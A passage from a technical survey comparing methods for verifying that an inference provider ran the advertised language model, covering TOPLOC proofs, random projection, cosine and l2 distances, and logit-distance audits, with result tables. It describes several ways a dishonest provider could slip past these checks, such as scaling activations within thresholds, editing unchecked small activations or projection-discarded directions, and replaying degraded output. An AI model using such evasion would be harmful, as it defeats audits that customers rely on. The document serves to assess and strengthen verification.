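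A block has more positions than a two-byte number can represent, so the provider also takes each position modulo a number that keeps all 128 distinct. Sending that number adds two bytes, bringing the proof to the 258 bytes that Ong and colleagues report.

### How the verifier checks it

The verifier replays the prompt and the reported tokens, finds the 128 largest activations in its own block and evaluates the provider's polynomial at those positions. It then counts the exponent mismatches and, where the exponents match, calculates the mean and median mantissa differences. For bf16, the thresholds are 38 mismatches, a mean difference of 10 and a median difference of 8.

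These thresholds leave some room for systematic changes. The example in Ong and colleagues' released software multiplies every activation by 1.01. With *k* = 4, all the exponents still match and the mean mantissa difference is between 1 and 2. By the same arithmetic, a provider could multiply every activation by about 1.04 and stay within the thresholds if there were no other noise. Multiplying the last activations by 1.04 multiplies every logit by 1.04, which makes the model slightly more likely to choose its top token.

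The software returns the three figures but no pass/fail result, so verifiers can set their own thresholds. It also makes a single proof for the whole prompt, so a prompt of several thousand tokens gets the same 128 values as 32 tokens of the answer.

### Results on honest and altered runs

Ong and colleagues varied the GPU type, the attention code and the degree of tensor parallelism (splitting each layer's work among several GPUs). The largest number of exponent mismatches in an honest run was 28 out of 128. When they altered the prompt, the smallest number was 67. In the notation used earlier, *H* is 28, *A* is 67 and *A*/*H* is 2.4. The threshold of 38 is between the two, closer to *H*.

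When the provider ran a different model, nearly all the exponents mismatched. Chance alone would produce this result if the two models shared no large positions. The polynomial would then return arbitrary 16-bit numbers, and since bf16 has 8 exponent bits, about one in 256 would have the right exponent, for an expected 0.5 matches among 128 positions. All the models in this test had been trained separately. The test didn't include a lightly retrained copy of the advertised model, which would be a harder case.

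The method also distinguished bf16 from fp32 without error. This is a large difference in precision, since honest fp32 runs differ from each other by far less than one bf16 rounding step. But a provider that advertises bf16 and wants to save money would move to 8 or 4 bits, which this test doesn't cover.

Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives in these tests. As with TAO's honest inputs, observing no false positives doesn't rule out a small false positive rate.

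### Elements near the cutoff

If the 128th largest activation is 12.06 and the 129th is 12, a single rounding step can swap them. The verifier then evaluates the polynomial at a position the provider didn't choose, gets an arbitrary number and almost always records an exponent mismatch. This harmless swap adds as much to the mismatch count as a badly wrong value would.

Crossing a power of two has a similar effect. A move from 15.94 to 16 is one bf16 step, but it changes the exponent. Large values seldom change exponents otherwise, so swaps at the cutoff probably account for many of the 28 mismatches in the worst honest run. These swaps are one reason the threshold must allow almost 30% of the positions to disagree.

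Ong and colleagues found that the affected share shrinks as *k* grows. For a rough idea of why, suppose that 131,072 values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that any value within 0.01 of the cutoff might cross it.

| *k* | Cutoff | Elements within 0.01 of the cutoff | Share of *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.30 | 9 | 7.1% |
| 1,024 | 2.66 | 61 | 5.9% |
| 65,536 | 0.67 | 1,666 | 2.5% |
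| 131,072 | none | 0 | 0% |

As *k* rises, the cutoff falls and more elements lie near it, but their number grows more slowly than *k*, so their share of the top *k* shrinks. This share falls slowly at first and reaches zero when *k* includes every element, because there is then no cutoff to cross. The actual percentages will differ from those for a bell curve because real activations have more extreme values. Raising *k* also makes the proof larger, at 2,050 bytes for 1,024 values, and the additional values are smaller and therefore noisier.

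A distance that measures how close the swapped values were would avoid the problem. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing language models, defines one for sets of top logits. If *ℓ* is the verifier's list of logits and *I* is the set of positions the provider claims, the distance is the smallest total change to *ℓ*, in the l1 norm, that would make *I* a correct top-*k* set.

Suppose the verifier's values are 5, 4, 3.99 and 1, and *k* is 2. If the provider claims the first and third positions, the distance is 0.01, because raising 3.99 to 4 is enough to make the claim valid. If it claims the first and fourth, the distance is 3. A mismatch count would score both claims as one wrong position.

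The same formula would work for activations, but TOPLOC's polynomial doesn't list the provider's positions. Sending the positions would take 272 bytes per block, slightly more than the current proof, and would still leave out the values. The distance also doesn't measure the size of changes that leave the top-*k* set intact, so it could replace only part of TOPLOC's test.

### Outliers that appear for every input

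Some dimensions hold large values whatever the input, which could make two unrelated runs look alike. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) searched for such dimensions in the last layers of eight models, using 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They called a dimension an outlier if its median activation was among the top 1% of all magnitudes in the layer. Llama 3-8B had 12 outliers and Gemma-9B had 6.

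TOPLOC takes its top 128 values from a block of 32 tokens. Twelve outlier dimensions occupy 384 positions in that block, and six occupy 192, so either group could fill the entire top 128. Whether it does depends on the exact values, because the top 128 are the largest 0.1% of the block, a stricter condition than the top 1%.

A run passes only if the exponents match in at least 90 of the 128 places, so matching positions alone isn't enough. In the altered-prompt tests, at most 61 exponents matched. The mantissa test adds protection, because two unrelated mantissas differ by about 43 on average, far above the threshold of 10. Persistent outliers would defeat the method only if their values also stayed within about 5% from one input to another. They reduce the number of values that respond to the input, but the published tests don't suggest that they make the comparison useless.

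Outliers would probably cause more trouble in earlier layers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the same channels of GPT2-Medium had outlier activations at every token position and for every input. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that outliers in layer outputs persist from the early layers through the middle ones and diminish in the last. A verifier who took the 128 largest activations from a middle layer might therefore learn mostly which model produced them, and little about the prompt.

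*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes massive activations, which are single extreme values that appear at very few tokens and don't overlap with the outlier dimensions. The paper reports 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layers of their models, which is another reason to prefer the last layer for a top-*k* comparison.

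Persistent outliers might also have made the test on different models easier. Separately trained models can have their outliers in different dimensions, so their top positions hardly overlap. A fine-tuned model starts with the original's outliers and probably keeps most of them.

### Edits to the smaller values

The remaining 99.9% of the block affects the result only if an element rises above the cutoff, yet these smaller values contribute a great deal to the model's output. Macocco and colleagues measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly with all its last-layer dimensions, without the outlier dimensions, and with only the outlier dimensions.

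| Model | All dimensions | Without outlier dimensions | Outlier dimensions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-9B | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-14B | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The outlier dimensions mostly make the model more likely to predict common tokens such as "the" and "in". If most of the top 128 activations come from these dimensions, the verifier is mainly checking values that on their own carry little information about which token should come next.

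A provider could exploit this by changing the last layer's output directly. A token's logit is the sum of these activations, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose the weights for one token have an average magnitude of 0.01, and the provider moves each of the 4,092 or so unchecked activations by 0.1 in the direction that favours that token. The logit rises by about 4, which is often enough to change the model's choice. If no activation crosses the cutoff, all three of TOPLOC's figures stay the same. Comparing the chosen tokens with the verifier's own logits would probably reveal the edit.

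The provider saves no money this way, since it has to run the correct model first. Edits that do save money, such as quantization, usually change every element, including the large ones, but the large values may not move far enough to detect.

### Small changes within the thresholds

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the margin for detecting fp8, an 8-bit floating-point format, is thin. The common version of fp8 has 3 mantissa bits, so its steps are 16 times as wide as those of bf16. Rounding a bf16 value to fp8 moves the mantissa by at most 8 bf16 steps and by 4 on average, and it pushes about 6 of 128 values up to the next power of two. A provider that only rounded its final activations to fp8 would be well within all three thresholds, before counting honest noise. Running the whole model in fp8 is different, because errors enter at every layer, and their effect on the last layer depends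 on how far they accumulate or average out.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that TOPLOC's single global threshold fails to detect minor deviations such as quantization. But they could detect such deviations from the same measurements by averaging them over many tokens and training a classifier to recognise a particular edit. The next table shows how many bytes per token this method needed to detect an attention cache stored in fp8. The AUC covers only false positive rates of at most 1%.

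| Target AUC | Llama 3.1-8B, same GPU type | Qwen3-30B-A3B, same GPU type | Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 provider and H200 verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.219 | 0.312 | 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.406 | 0.438 | 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.625 | 0.562 | 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 54 |

TOPLOC's standard proof uses about 8 bytes per token, so proof size isn't an obstacle when the hardware matches. With different GPU types, the same model needs more than 20 times as much data to reach an AUC of 0.95, because noise from honest runs hides more of the signal. The classifiers were also trained on examples of the edit they were looking for, which a verifier may not have. In the same tests, random projections of the whole vector usually needed less data than the largest values.

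Ong and colleagues also list minor prompt changes and slight fine-tuning as difficult cases, since both can leave the largest last-layer values almost unchanged. Replacing one adjective in a long prompt may barely affect most of the tokens that follow, but a hidden instruction to promote a product may affect every sentence of an answer.

An outside test supports this. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) ran 100 attacks on LLaMA2, each with ten random seeds, and TOPLOC detected 82.59% of them. TOPLOC was nearly perfect on the kind of prompt attack its developers had used, but it did worse when the provider added noise to early layers, made low-rank edits to the weights (changes built from a few simple patterns), or swapped names and adjectives in the prompt.

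Baser and colleagues were testing TOPLOC against their own method, which scored 96.02%. Another of their results also suggests caution, because they describe comparing raw last-layer activations as a high-accuracy upper limit, but their results table gives that comparison a detection rate of 0%. The raw activations contain everything TOPLOC uses, so the rates must depend heavily on the decision rule applied to each method. The kinds of attack that TOPLOC missed are more informative than the exact percentage, and they match the limits its developers had already described.

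The 100% figure is therefore accurate for the edits in the original tests, which were separately trained models, substantial prompt changes and a switch between bf16 and fp32. It isn't an estimate of how often the method would catch a provider who made a smaller edit.

### Use in deployed systems

Prime Intellect, the company that developed TOPLOC, has used it to check work from volunteers' computers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., 2025) describes the reinforcement learning of a model with 32 billion weights. Contributors around the world generated answers, and trusted machines checked them and updated the model. Building the proofs on CPUs while the GPUs kept working reduced token output by only about 1%.

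TOPLOC couldn't show that the model had chosen the text, so the team added other checks. A contributor could save work by ending an answer early, so the verifier required the end-of-answer token to have a probability above 0.1. It also examined the probabilities the correct model gave to the reported tokens, many of which fall into a second cluster near zero when a smaller model has written the text.

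Jaghouar and colleagues write that the proofs reliably detect quantized models. This claim is stronger than the thin fp8 margin supports, and it conflicts with what Karvonen and colleagues found for fixed thresholds.

A second version followed within weeks. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes an extension for models too large for one machine, where each contributor runs a few layers and sends the activations to the next. The verifier accepts the whole group's work if the final output passes. Otherwise, it replays one stage at a time to find the first faulty contributor. It also checks how the software drew each token, using random numbers that it can reproduce.

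Prime Intellect used this version to produce 4 million reasoning samples on 1,253 GPUs, ranging from consumer cards to H200s. Its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that checking took a median of 25 times less compute than repeating the generation, with a false positive rate of 0.000925%, or 37 penalties. Dividing 37 by 4 million gives exactly this rate, so the company appears to have counted every penalty as a false alarm. The result is good evidence that honest contributors on mixed hardware rarely fail the check, but it doesn't show how many dishonest ones passed, because nobody planted known edits among the samples.

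## Distance and angle between whole activation vectors

TOPLOC compares only about 0.1% of a block's activations. A distance over the whole vector uses all of them, so the small changes that quantization makes throughout the vector can add up in the result.

Suppose honest noise moves each of 4,096 activations by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. The squared l2 distance then averages 0.41 and, if the noise follows a bell curve, varies by about 2.2% from token to token. If an edit adds an independent error of 0.005 to every activation, the average rises by 25%, which is 11 times that spread. A single activation would not reveal the edit, because its typical error rises only from 0.01 to 0.011. Real noise is less regular, because some tokens are noisier than others and outliers have larger errors, so the actual advantage of comparing whole vectors is smaller.

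The drawback is size. In bf16, 4,096 activations take 8 kilobytes per token, about a thousand times as much as a TOPLOC proof.

### Random projection

Karvonen and colleagues reduce each vector to *k* numbers with a method called Activation-DiFR. The two parties use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix *P*, which has *k* rows and one column for each of the *D* activations. The rows are at right angles to one another and have length 1. The provider multiplies its activation vector *a* by *P* and sends the *k* results. The verifier replays the text, multiplies its own vector *â* by the same matrix and computes

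*d* = ‖*Pa* − *Pâ*‖₂

Matrix multiplication is linear, so *Pa* − *Pâ* equals *P*(*a* − *â*). Each kept number therefore measures *a* − *â* along one random direction. Over a full set of *D* perpendicular directions, the squares of these numbers would add up to the full squared distance. The directions are random, so *k* of them contribute *k*/*D* of that total on average. Multiplying *d*² by *D*/*k* gives an estimate of the total that is correct on average.

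A single estimate can still be far off. When *k* is much smaller than *D*, the kept numbers behave almost like *k* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The sum of their squares has a relative standard deviation of about √(2/*k*), which is 50% for *k* = 8 and 25% for *k* = 32. The estimated distance has about half that relative standard deviation.

Karvonen and colleagues justify the method with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection roughly preserves all the distances within a set of vectors if it keeps enough numbers per vector. They keep fewer than the lemma requires. For a thousand vectors and errors of up to 50% in squared distance, a standard version requires more than 300. The verifier can use fewer because it averages over tokens. With *k* = 8 and 16 tokens, the spread due to projection falls to about 12.5%, provided that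 the differences at different tokens point in unrelated directions or each token gets a new projection matrix.

A provider who knows the projection matrix in advance could also evade detection by editing the activations only in directions the projection discards. With *k* = 32 and *D* = 4,096, there are 4,064 such independent directions. Drawing the seed after the provider has committed to its activations would prevent this evasion, but the provider would have to store the full vectors until the draw.

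Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider using a degraded model would also have to run the correct model to produce valid numbers, and so would save nothing. This is probably too strong, because the provider could generate the text with the degraded model and then run the finished text through the correct model, which is faster than generating the text with the correct model.

Outliers remain a problem after projection. In the eight-number example, each kept number is a weighted sum of all eight elements, with weights of about 0.35 in size. The honest run's change from 1000 to 1004 shifts a kept number by about 1.4, while edit A's three changes of 1 together shift it by about 0.6. The honest run therefore usually has a larger projected distance than edit A, just as it has a larger full l2 distance. Projection also spreads the outlier's noise across every kept number, so the verifier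 can no longer exclude that one element.

### Detecting quantization from a few tokens

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models, with about a million output tokens per setup. They averaged the distance over a batch of tokens, trained a classifier on half the data and tested it on the other half. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. The restricted AUC covers only false positive rates up to 1%.

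| Tokens averaged | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, restricted AUC | fp8 cache, AUC | fp8 cache, restricted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9911 | 0.6658 | 0.9206 | 0.5115 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.9854 | 0.9507 | 0.5706 |
| 4 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9836 | 0.6999 |
| 8 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9982 | 0.9294 |
| 16 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9984 |

The paper's main claim is that two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an ordinary AUC above 0.999. A verifier who can tolerate only 1% false alarms needs about four tokens. Detecting an attention cache stored in fp8 takes about 16 tokens on this model, but only about four on Llama 3.1 8B with *k* = 8.

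The ordinary AUC is also inflated in this test. From a single token, it was about 0.85 for runs where the provider changed only the random seed or the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Neither setting affects the activations for a given text, so the distance shouldn't detect them. A likely cause, which Karvonen and colleagues describe, is that their honest pool mixes several hardware setups while each altered run uses only one. The AUC of 0.92 for the fp8 cache is therefore weak evidence that the distance detects it. The restricted score is about 0.51 for the seed, the temperature and the fp8 cache, so one token is not enough to detect any of them at a low false positive rate.

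*VeriLLM* (2025), a framework for checking decentralised inference, reports a smaller test on more dissimilar hardware. It compared hidden states (the activation vectors passed between layers) from Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4 and an RTX 5090. Replacing the model with a quantized copy caused a substantially larger deviation than the difference in hardware did, and simple statistical tests separated the two cases.

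### Cost compared with TOPLOC

Activation-DiFR needed less data than TOPLOC to detect an fp8 cache in every setting tested. The table gives the bytes per token it needed, with the percentage of TOPLOC's figure in brackets. The targets are restricted AUCs.

| Target AUC | Llama 3.1 8B, same GPU type | Qwen3-30B-A3B, same GPU type | Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 provider and H200 verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
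| 0.95 | 0.125 (57%) | 0.156 (50%) | 1.438 (20%) |
| 0.99 | 0.219 (54%) | 0.219 (50%) | 2 (14%) |
| 0.999 | 0.312 (50%) | 0.281 (50%) | 7.25 (23%) |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 (50%) | 0.375 (50%) | 30 (56%) |

To reach an AUC of 0.999, projection needs 0.312 bytes on Llama, against 0.625 for the largest activations, and 7.25 against 32 on Qwen with different GPUs. The comparison used the same runs, edit and kind of classifier for both methods, so it is good evidence that, for this edit, a projected number gives the verifier more information than one of the largest activations does.

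The exact saving is less certain, because Karvonen and colleagues counted one byte for each kept number and didn't measure the size of real messages. TOPLOC's coefficients take two bytes each. If projected numbers also take two, both message sizes double and the ratio stays the same. If projected numbers need four bytes, as in fp32, the twofold advantage on matching hardware disappears.

The comparison also doesn't show which method is better at catching a hidden prompt, a fine-tuned model or a provider who tries to evade the check, or how either would perform with a threshold set from honest runs alone. The saving may matter little, since even 32 bytes per token is only 32 megabytes for a million tokens.

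### Cosine similarity and scale

Cosine similarity also uses every activation, but it doesn't change when they are all multiplied by the same positive number. If honest noise is spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions, only 1/4,096 of its squared size changes the vector's length. The rest changes its direction, so the cosine distance is almost exactly half the squared relative l2 distance, and the two measures rank runs in the same order. Cosine does better only when honest noise changes the length much more than the direction, as in the eight-number example.

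A change of scale may or may not affect the logits, depending on where it happens. Many language models normalise the final vector before computing logits, dividing it by a measure of its size. Scaling the vector before that step cancels out, so it is sensible to ignore it. Scaling it afterwards multiplies every logit by the same factor, as a change of temperature would, but the cosine distance is still zero and so misses the change.

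Multiplying a middle layer's activation vector by a constant factor usually affects the output. Later layers add their results to the vector, so doubling it halves their relative influence. Cosine similarity can't detect the scaling at that layer, but it might detect the resulting change in direction at a later one.

*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) reports cosine similarity but uses the maximum elementwise difference to detect a provider who reuses an earlier image computation for a similar request. The paper tested this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 1,000 inputs with 50 steps each. The cosine similarities show that the earlier computation and the requested one diverge. For the smallest change to the input, the maximum elementwise difference was at least 0.00293 at every step, about six times the largest tolerance considered.

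### A few dimensions can determine the angle

Each dimension adds one term to the cosine similarity. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calculated these terms for 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four older language models. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 supplied more than 99% of the average similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, one dimension supplied 76%.

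A large but constant term would only raise every similarity by the same amount, so they also tested which dimensions made the similarities vary. They removed the dominant dimension and measured how well the remaining 767 explained the original similarities. These explained 2.8% of the variance in XLNet's last layer and 4.6% in BERT's second-to-last layer. In GPT-2 and XLNet, cosine similarity mostly measured the dominant dimensions, and removing those barely changed the models' predictions.

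Current models still have extreme activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 recent models on 5,000 texts. In 20 of them, they found activations that were above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same vector. The size varied widely:

| Model | Largest activation | Median magnitude in that vector |
|---|---|---|
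| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | 0.225 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 696,320 | 31.2 |

In the Qwen3-8B vector, one bf16 rounding step at the largest activation is 128, about 40 times the median magnitude. If the other 4,095 activations follow a bell curve, their l2 norm is about 300. A provider could then set all of them to zero and produce a relative l2 distance of about 0.017 and a cosine distance of about 0.00014.

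Vectors with massive activations may be rare. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found massive activations only in the intermediate layers and in a few dimensions of Llama and Qwen models. However, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports them at every token in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, with magnitudes that grow with model size. Different definitions could explain the disagreement. A verifier who compares middle layers should check how common they are in the particular model, and might need to exclude some tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, a token with a massive activation keeps nearly the same vector whatever the input, so a verifier can learn almost nothing about the prompt from its angle.

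The last layer is usually safer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that activations in Llama-3-8B grew gradually and reached only 30 to 40 in the final layers. But Macocco and colleagues found 12 outlier dimensions in that model's last layer, which were on average 11.9 standard deviations above the mean magnitude. By a rough calculation, these 0.3% of dimensions hold about a quarter of the vector's squared length, which is substantial but not enough to determine the angle by themselves.

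Unrelated inputs can also produce very similar vectors. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) used sentences in ten languages and found an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between random hidden states in Qwen3-8B. In one layer, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance. OPT-6.7B, an older model, had the same average similarity but needed 3,477 directions to reach 98%. This suggests that OPT's vectors share a large constant part, which a verifier could subtract before measuring the angle. In Qwen3-8B, two directions would still dominate the result after the average was subtracted.

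### How far apart honest runs are

Whether a similarity of 0.99 is high depends on how similar honest runs are. Khatri measured this for three models while studying probes, small classifiers that monitor a model by reading its activations. Khatri ran the same texts with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in three number formats, and recorded activations at four depths. The table gives the median relative l2 distance at the last token of the prompt.

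| What changed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000005 |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | not usable |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.0049 |
| Format, fp32 to bf16 | 0.010 (GPU also changed) | 0.0085 (GPU also changed) | 0.0044 |

These figures follow the same pattern as Khatri's ULP counts. Noise in bf16 is nearly eight times that in fp16, and for Gemma, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations slightly further than switching from fp32 to bf16 did.

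A relative l2 distance of 0.01 corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99995. Random hidden states in Qwen3-8B have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, so their average cosine distance is at least 200 times that of a typical honest pair. Cosine similarity can still separate unrelated inputs in such a model, but a threshold of 0.99 would accept many of them, so the threshold has to be much closer to 1.

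Relative l2 distance makes it easy to detect when two runs are processing different tokens. In an early layer, nearly all honest bf16 distances at the prompt were between 0.001 and 0.032. Distances between runs processing different tokens were usually between 0.3 and 3.

The ranking of the models depends on the measure. In bf16, Gemma was the noisiest by median ULP distance but the quietest by relative l2 distance. Outliers may explain this, though Khatri didn't test it. If one huge activation provides most of a vector's length, the relative l2 distance is close to that activation's relative error. One bf16 step is 0.4% to 0.8% of a number, and Gemma's relative l2 distance of 0.49% falls in that range. Chen and colleagues also found activations as large as 245,760 in this model.

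Later layers were typically only 1.6 times as noisy as an early one, so similar relative thresholds may work for several layers. Each batch size also acted like an independent draw of noise. The distance between batch sizes 4 and 16 was about the same as between 4 and 8, not the sum of the distances from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16. A verifier can therefore reduce the noise by averaging its own runs at different batch sizes. Averaging four runs would lower the typical honest distance by about 21% but take four times the compute.

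Khatri also compared the overall geometry of the two runs using linear CKA, which measures whether the same inputs lie near each other in both. The score was at least 0.995 at the prompt in every comparison. CKA requires many inputs, and rotating or uniformly rescaling all of their activations doesn't change it, so a provider could make large edits of either kind and still score 1. The overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours was more sensitive, but bf16 noise alone reduced it to 0.95 in an honest run.

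Small distances don't guarantee the same behaviour. Changing the batch size in bf16 altered 0.14% of the probes' verdicts at the prompt but changed the model's first generated token for 2.1% of inputs. Khatri studied only honest runs, so a verifier can learn the size of the noise from the results, but not the size of any edit.

### Dividing each dimension by its honest noise

A verifier can keep noisy dimensions from dominating by measuring each one in units of its own noise. Let *sᵢ* be the standard deviation of the difference between two honest runs in dimension *i*. The scaled distance is

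*d* = √( (1/*D*) × Σ ((*yᵢ* − *xᵢ*) / *sᵢ*)² )

An honest run scores about 1 on average. In the eight-number example, suppose calibration gives *sᵢ* equal to one bf16 step for the first seven elements and 0.002 for the last, which is affected by cancellation. The honest run then scores 0.5, and edits A, B and C score about 34, 187 and 159. The noise values were chosen to match the honest run, so the example shows how the method works but isn't evidence of how well it works on real models.

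Timkey and van Schijndel use a similar remedy, standardization, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation across tokens. This made cosine similarity agree better with human judgments of word similarity in nearly every layer they tested. Verification should divide by honest noise instead, because variation across tokens is the wrong scale for it. If a dimension stays near 1000 with a standard deviation of 2 across tokens, a single bf16 step of 4 counts as two standard deviations, but as only about one unit of honest noise.

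Calibration needs little computation for a single pair of setups. With *m* independent samples, the estimate of each *sᵢ* has a relative error of about 1/√(2*m*), so 50 samples give 10% and 5,000 give 1%. Every token supplies a sample for every dimension, though neighbouring tokens may not be independent. Storing *sᵢ* for 4,096 dimensions in fp32 takes 16 kilobytes per layer. The verifier must repeat calibration for each pair of hardware and software setups it accepts, so four setups require six calibrations.

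Noise also depends on the token, which is a harder problem. In bf16, rounding errors grow with an activation's size, so a single value of *sᵢ* is too small for tokens with massive activations and too large for others. *sᵢ* also needs a minimum value, or the formula divides by zero in dimensions with no measured noise. Khatri's fp32 runs of Llama and Qwen would mostly have this problem, because changing the batch size left their prompt activations identical.

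Noise in different dimensions can also be correlated. Khatri found that the noise was usually largest in the directions in which the activations varied most. A fuller correction replaces the separate *sᵢ* with a covariance matrix, which records how the errors in every pair of dimensions vary together. For 4,096 dimensions, this matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the verifier needs at least 4,096 independent samples to invert it.

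Both parties could also divide by *sᵢ* before applying a random projection. The provider would still send only *k* numbers, but noise from outliers would no longer dominate them.

No published work appears to have tested this scaling for verifying activations. Recent verification papers mostly use simpler scales. *Trusting What You Cannot See* divides by the length of the whole vector. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) averages absolute differences within each layer and then across layers, so layers with large activations can dominate the result.

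The closest tested method applies to weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) compares quantized copies of a model by dividing each weight's change by the standard deviation of all weights in its tensor, then calculating the share of weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. The test flagged no honest copy at the chosen thresholds, but it uses a single scale for each tensor, based on the weights' spread rather than their honest noise.

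For attention, *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) adds up logarithmic errors with a separate coefficient for each element. Before the coefficients are applied, doubling a small element therefore produces the same error as doubling a large one. According to the paper, altered output passes if the weighted errors cancel exactly. Logarithms require positive numbers, so they suit the exponentials inside attention but not ordinary activations, which can be negative or zero.

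## Comparing logits and chosen tokens

Activations affect a customer only through the logits and the tokens that the software picks from them. Comparing logits or tokens ignores differences in activations that don't affect the output. It can also expose a provider who slightly changes thousands of small activations to favour one token, which a top-k comparison of activations can miss. And it covers the final matrix multiplication from activations to logits, which a check on last-layer activations leaves out.

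### From logits to probabilities

Raw logits are a poor basis for a distance. From the logits *ℓ*, softmax gives token *i* the probability

*pᵢ* = e^*ℓᵢ* / (e^*ℓ*₁ + … + e^*ℓₙ*)

Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e^5, so no probability changes. But with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the size Llama 3.1 uses, the l2 distance between the original and shifted logits is 5 × √128,256, or about 1,790. Raising a single token's logit by 10 gives an l2 distance of only 10, even though it multiplies that token's odds by about 22,000.

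The verifier can remove a uniform shift by centring, which means subtracting each list's own mean. Even then, all 128,256 tokens count equally, though nearly all of them have almost no chance of being the next one. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching between bf16 and fp16 typically changes each logit by about 0.026. Independent differences of that size across the whole vocabulary give an l2 distance of about 9.3, nearly as much as the edit that raised one logit by 10.

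Turning the logits into probabilities solves both problems. Let *p* be the verifier's probabilities and *q* the provider's. Two distances are common:

- Total variation distance is ½ × (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + … + |*pₙ* − *qₙ*|). It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two runs give to any set of tokens.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*q*₁) + … + *pₙ* ln(*pₙ*/*qₙ*). It is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Swapping *p* and *q* usually changes it.

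Total variation distance and KL divergence can rank changes differently. If a 50–50 choice between two tokens becomes 60–40, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the KL divergence is 0.020. If a 99–1 choice becomes 99.99–0.01, the total variation distance is 0.0099, but the KL divergence is 0.036. KL divergence is therefore better for detecting when a provider has almost eliminated a rare token. It becomes infinite if the provider's run gives zero probability to a token that the verifier's run allows, which can happen when the software discards all but the most likely tokens before choosing one.

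Changes to the logits are also harder to detect from probabilities when the model is confident. Raising one token's logit by 1 gives a total variation distance of 0.23 if that token and one other each started with a probability of 50%, but only 0.0017 if it started at 0.1%. Most of the evidence therefore comes from positions where the model is uncertain.

### The logit distance distribution

*IMMACULATE* examines the distribution of these distances over many tokens. The provider stores its logits while generating an answer and sends the customer a hash of them. If an auditor selects that answer, a high-precision copy of the declared model replays the same tokens, and the provider computes the distance between the two sets of logits at each step. These distances form the logit distance distribution.

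The provider runs the replay itself, inside a protected part of a processor or with a cryptographic proof, so the auditor never sees the weights. The proof also confirms that the tokens follow from the stored logits and the random seed.

Some models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. A tiny difference in scores can change which experts are chosen, and with them everything computed afterward. The replay therefore uses the provider's choice of experts and separately measures how close that choice was to the correct one.

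The auditor flags an answer if more than a fraction *t*₂ of its tokens have a total variation distance above *t*₁.

The experiments used 500 questions from each of three datasets, covering mathematics and general knowledge. Honest runs used bf16, and the reference used fp32. The altered runs either stored numbers in fp8 or replaced the model with a smaller one from the same family. The table shows the share of tokens above each distance.

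| Model | Run | Above 0.1 | Above 0.2 | Above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | Honest bf16 | 0.017% | 0.0017% | 0.00019% |
| | fp8 | 1.7% | 0.23% | 0.054% |
| | LLaMA3-8B instead | 11% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Honest bf16 | 0.17% | 0.025% | 0.006% |
| | fp8 | 4.8% | 1.1% | 0.42% |
| | Qwen3-14B instead | 28% | 20% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Honest bf16 | 0.074% | 0.0026% | 0.00047% |
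| | fp8 | 5.5% | 1.0% | 0.23% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Honest bf16 | 0.0066% | 0.0006% | 0.000085% |
| | fp8 | 1.6% | 0.19% | 0.053% |

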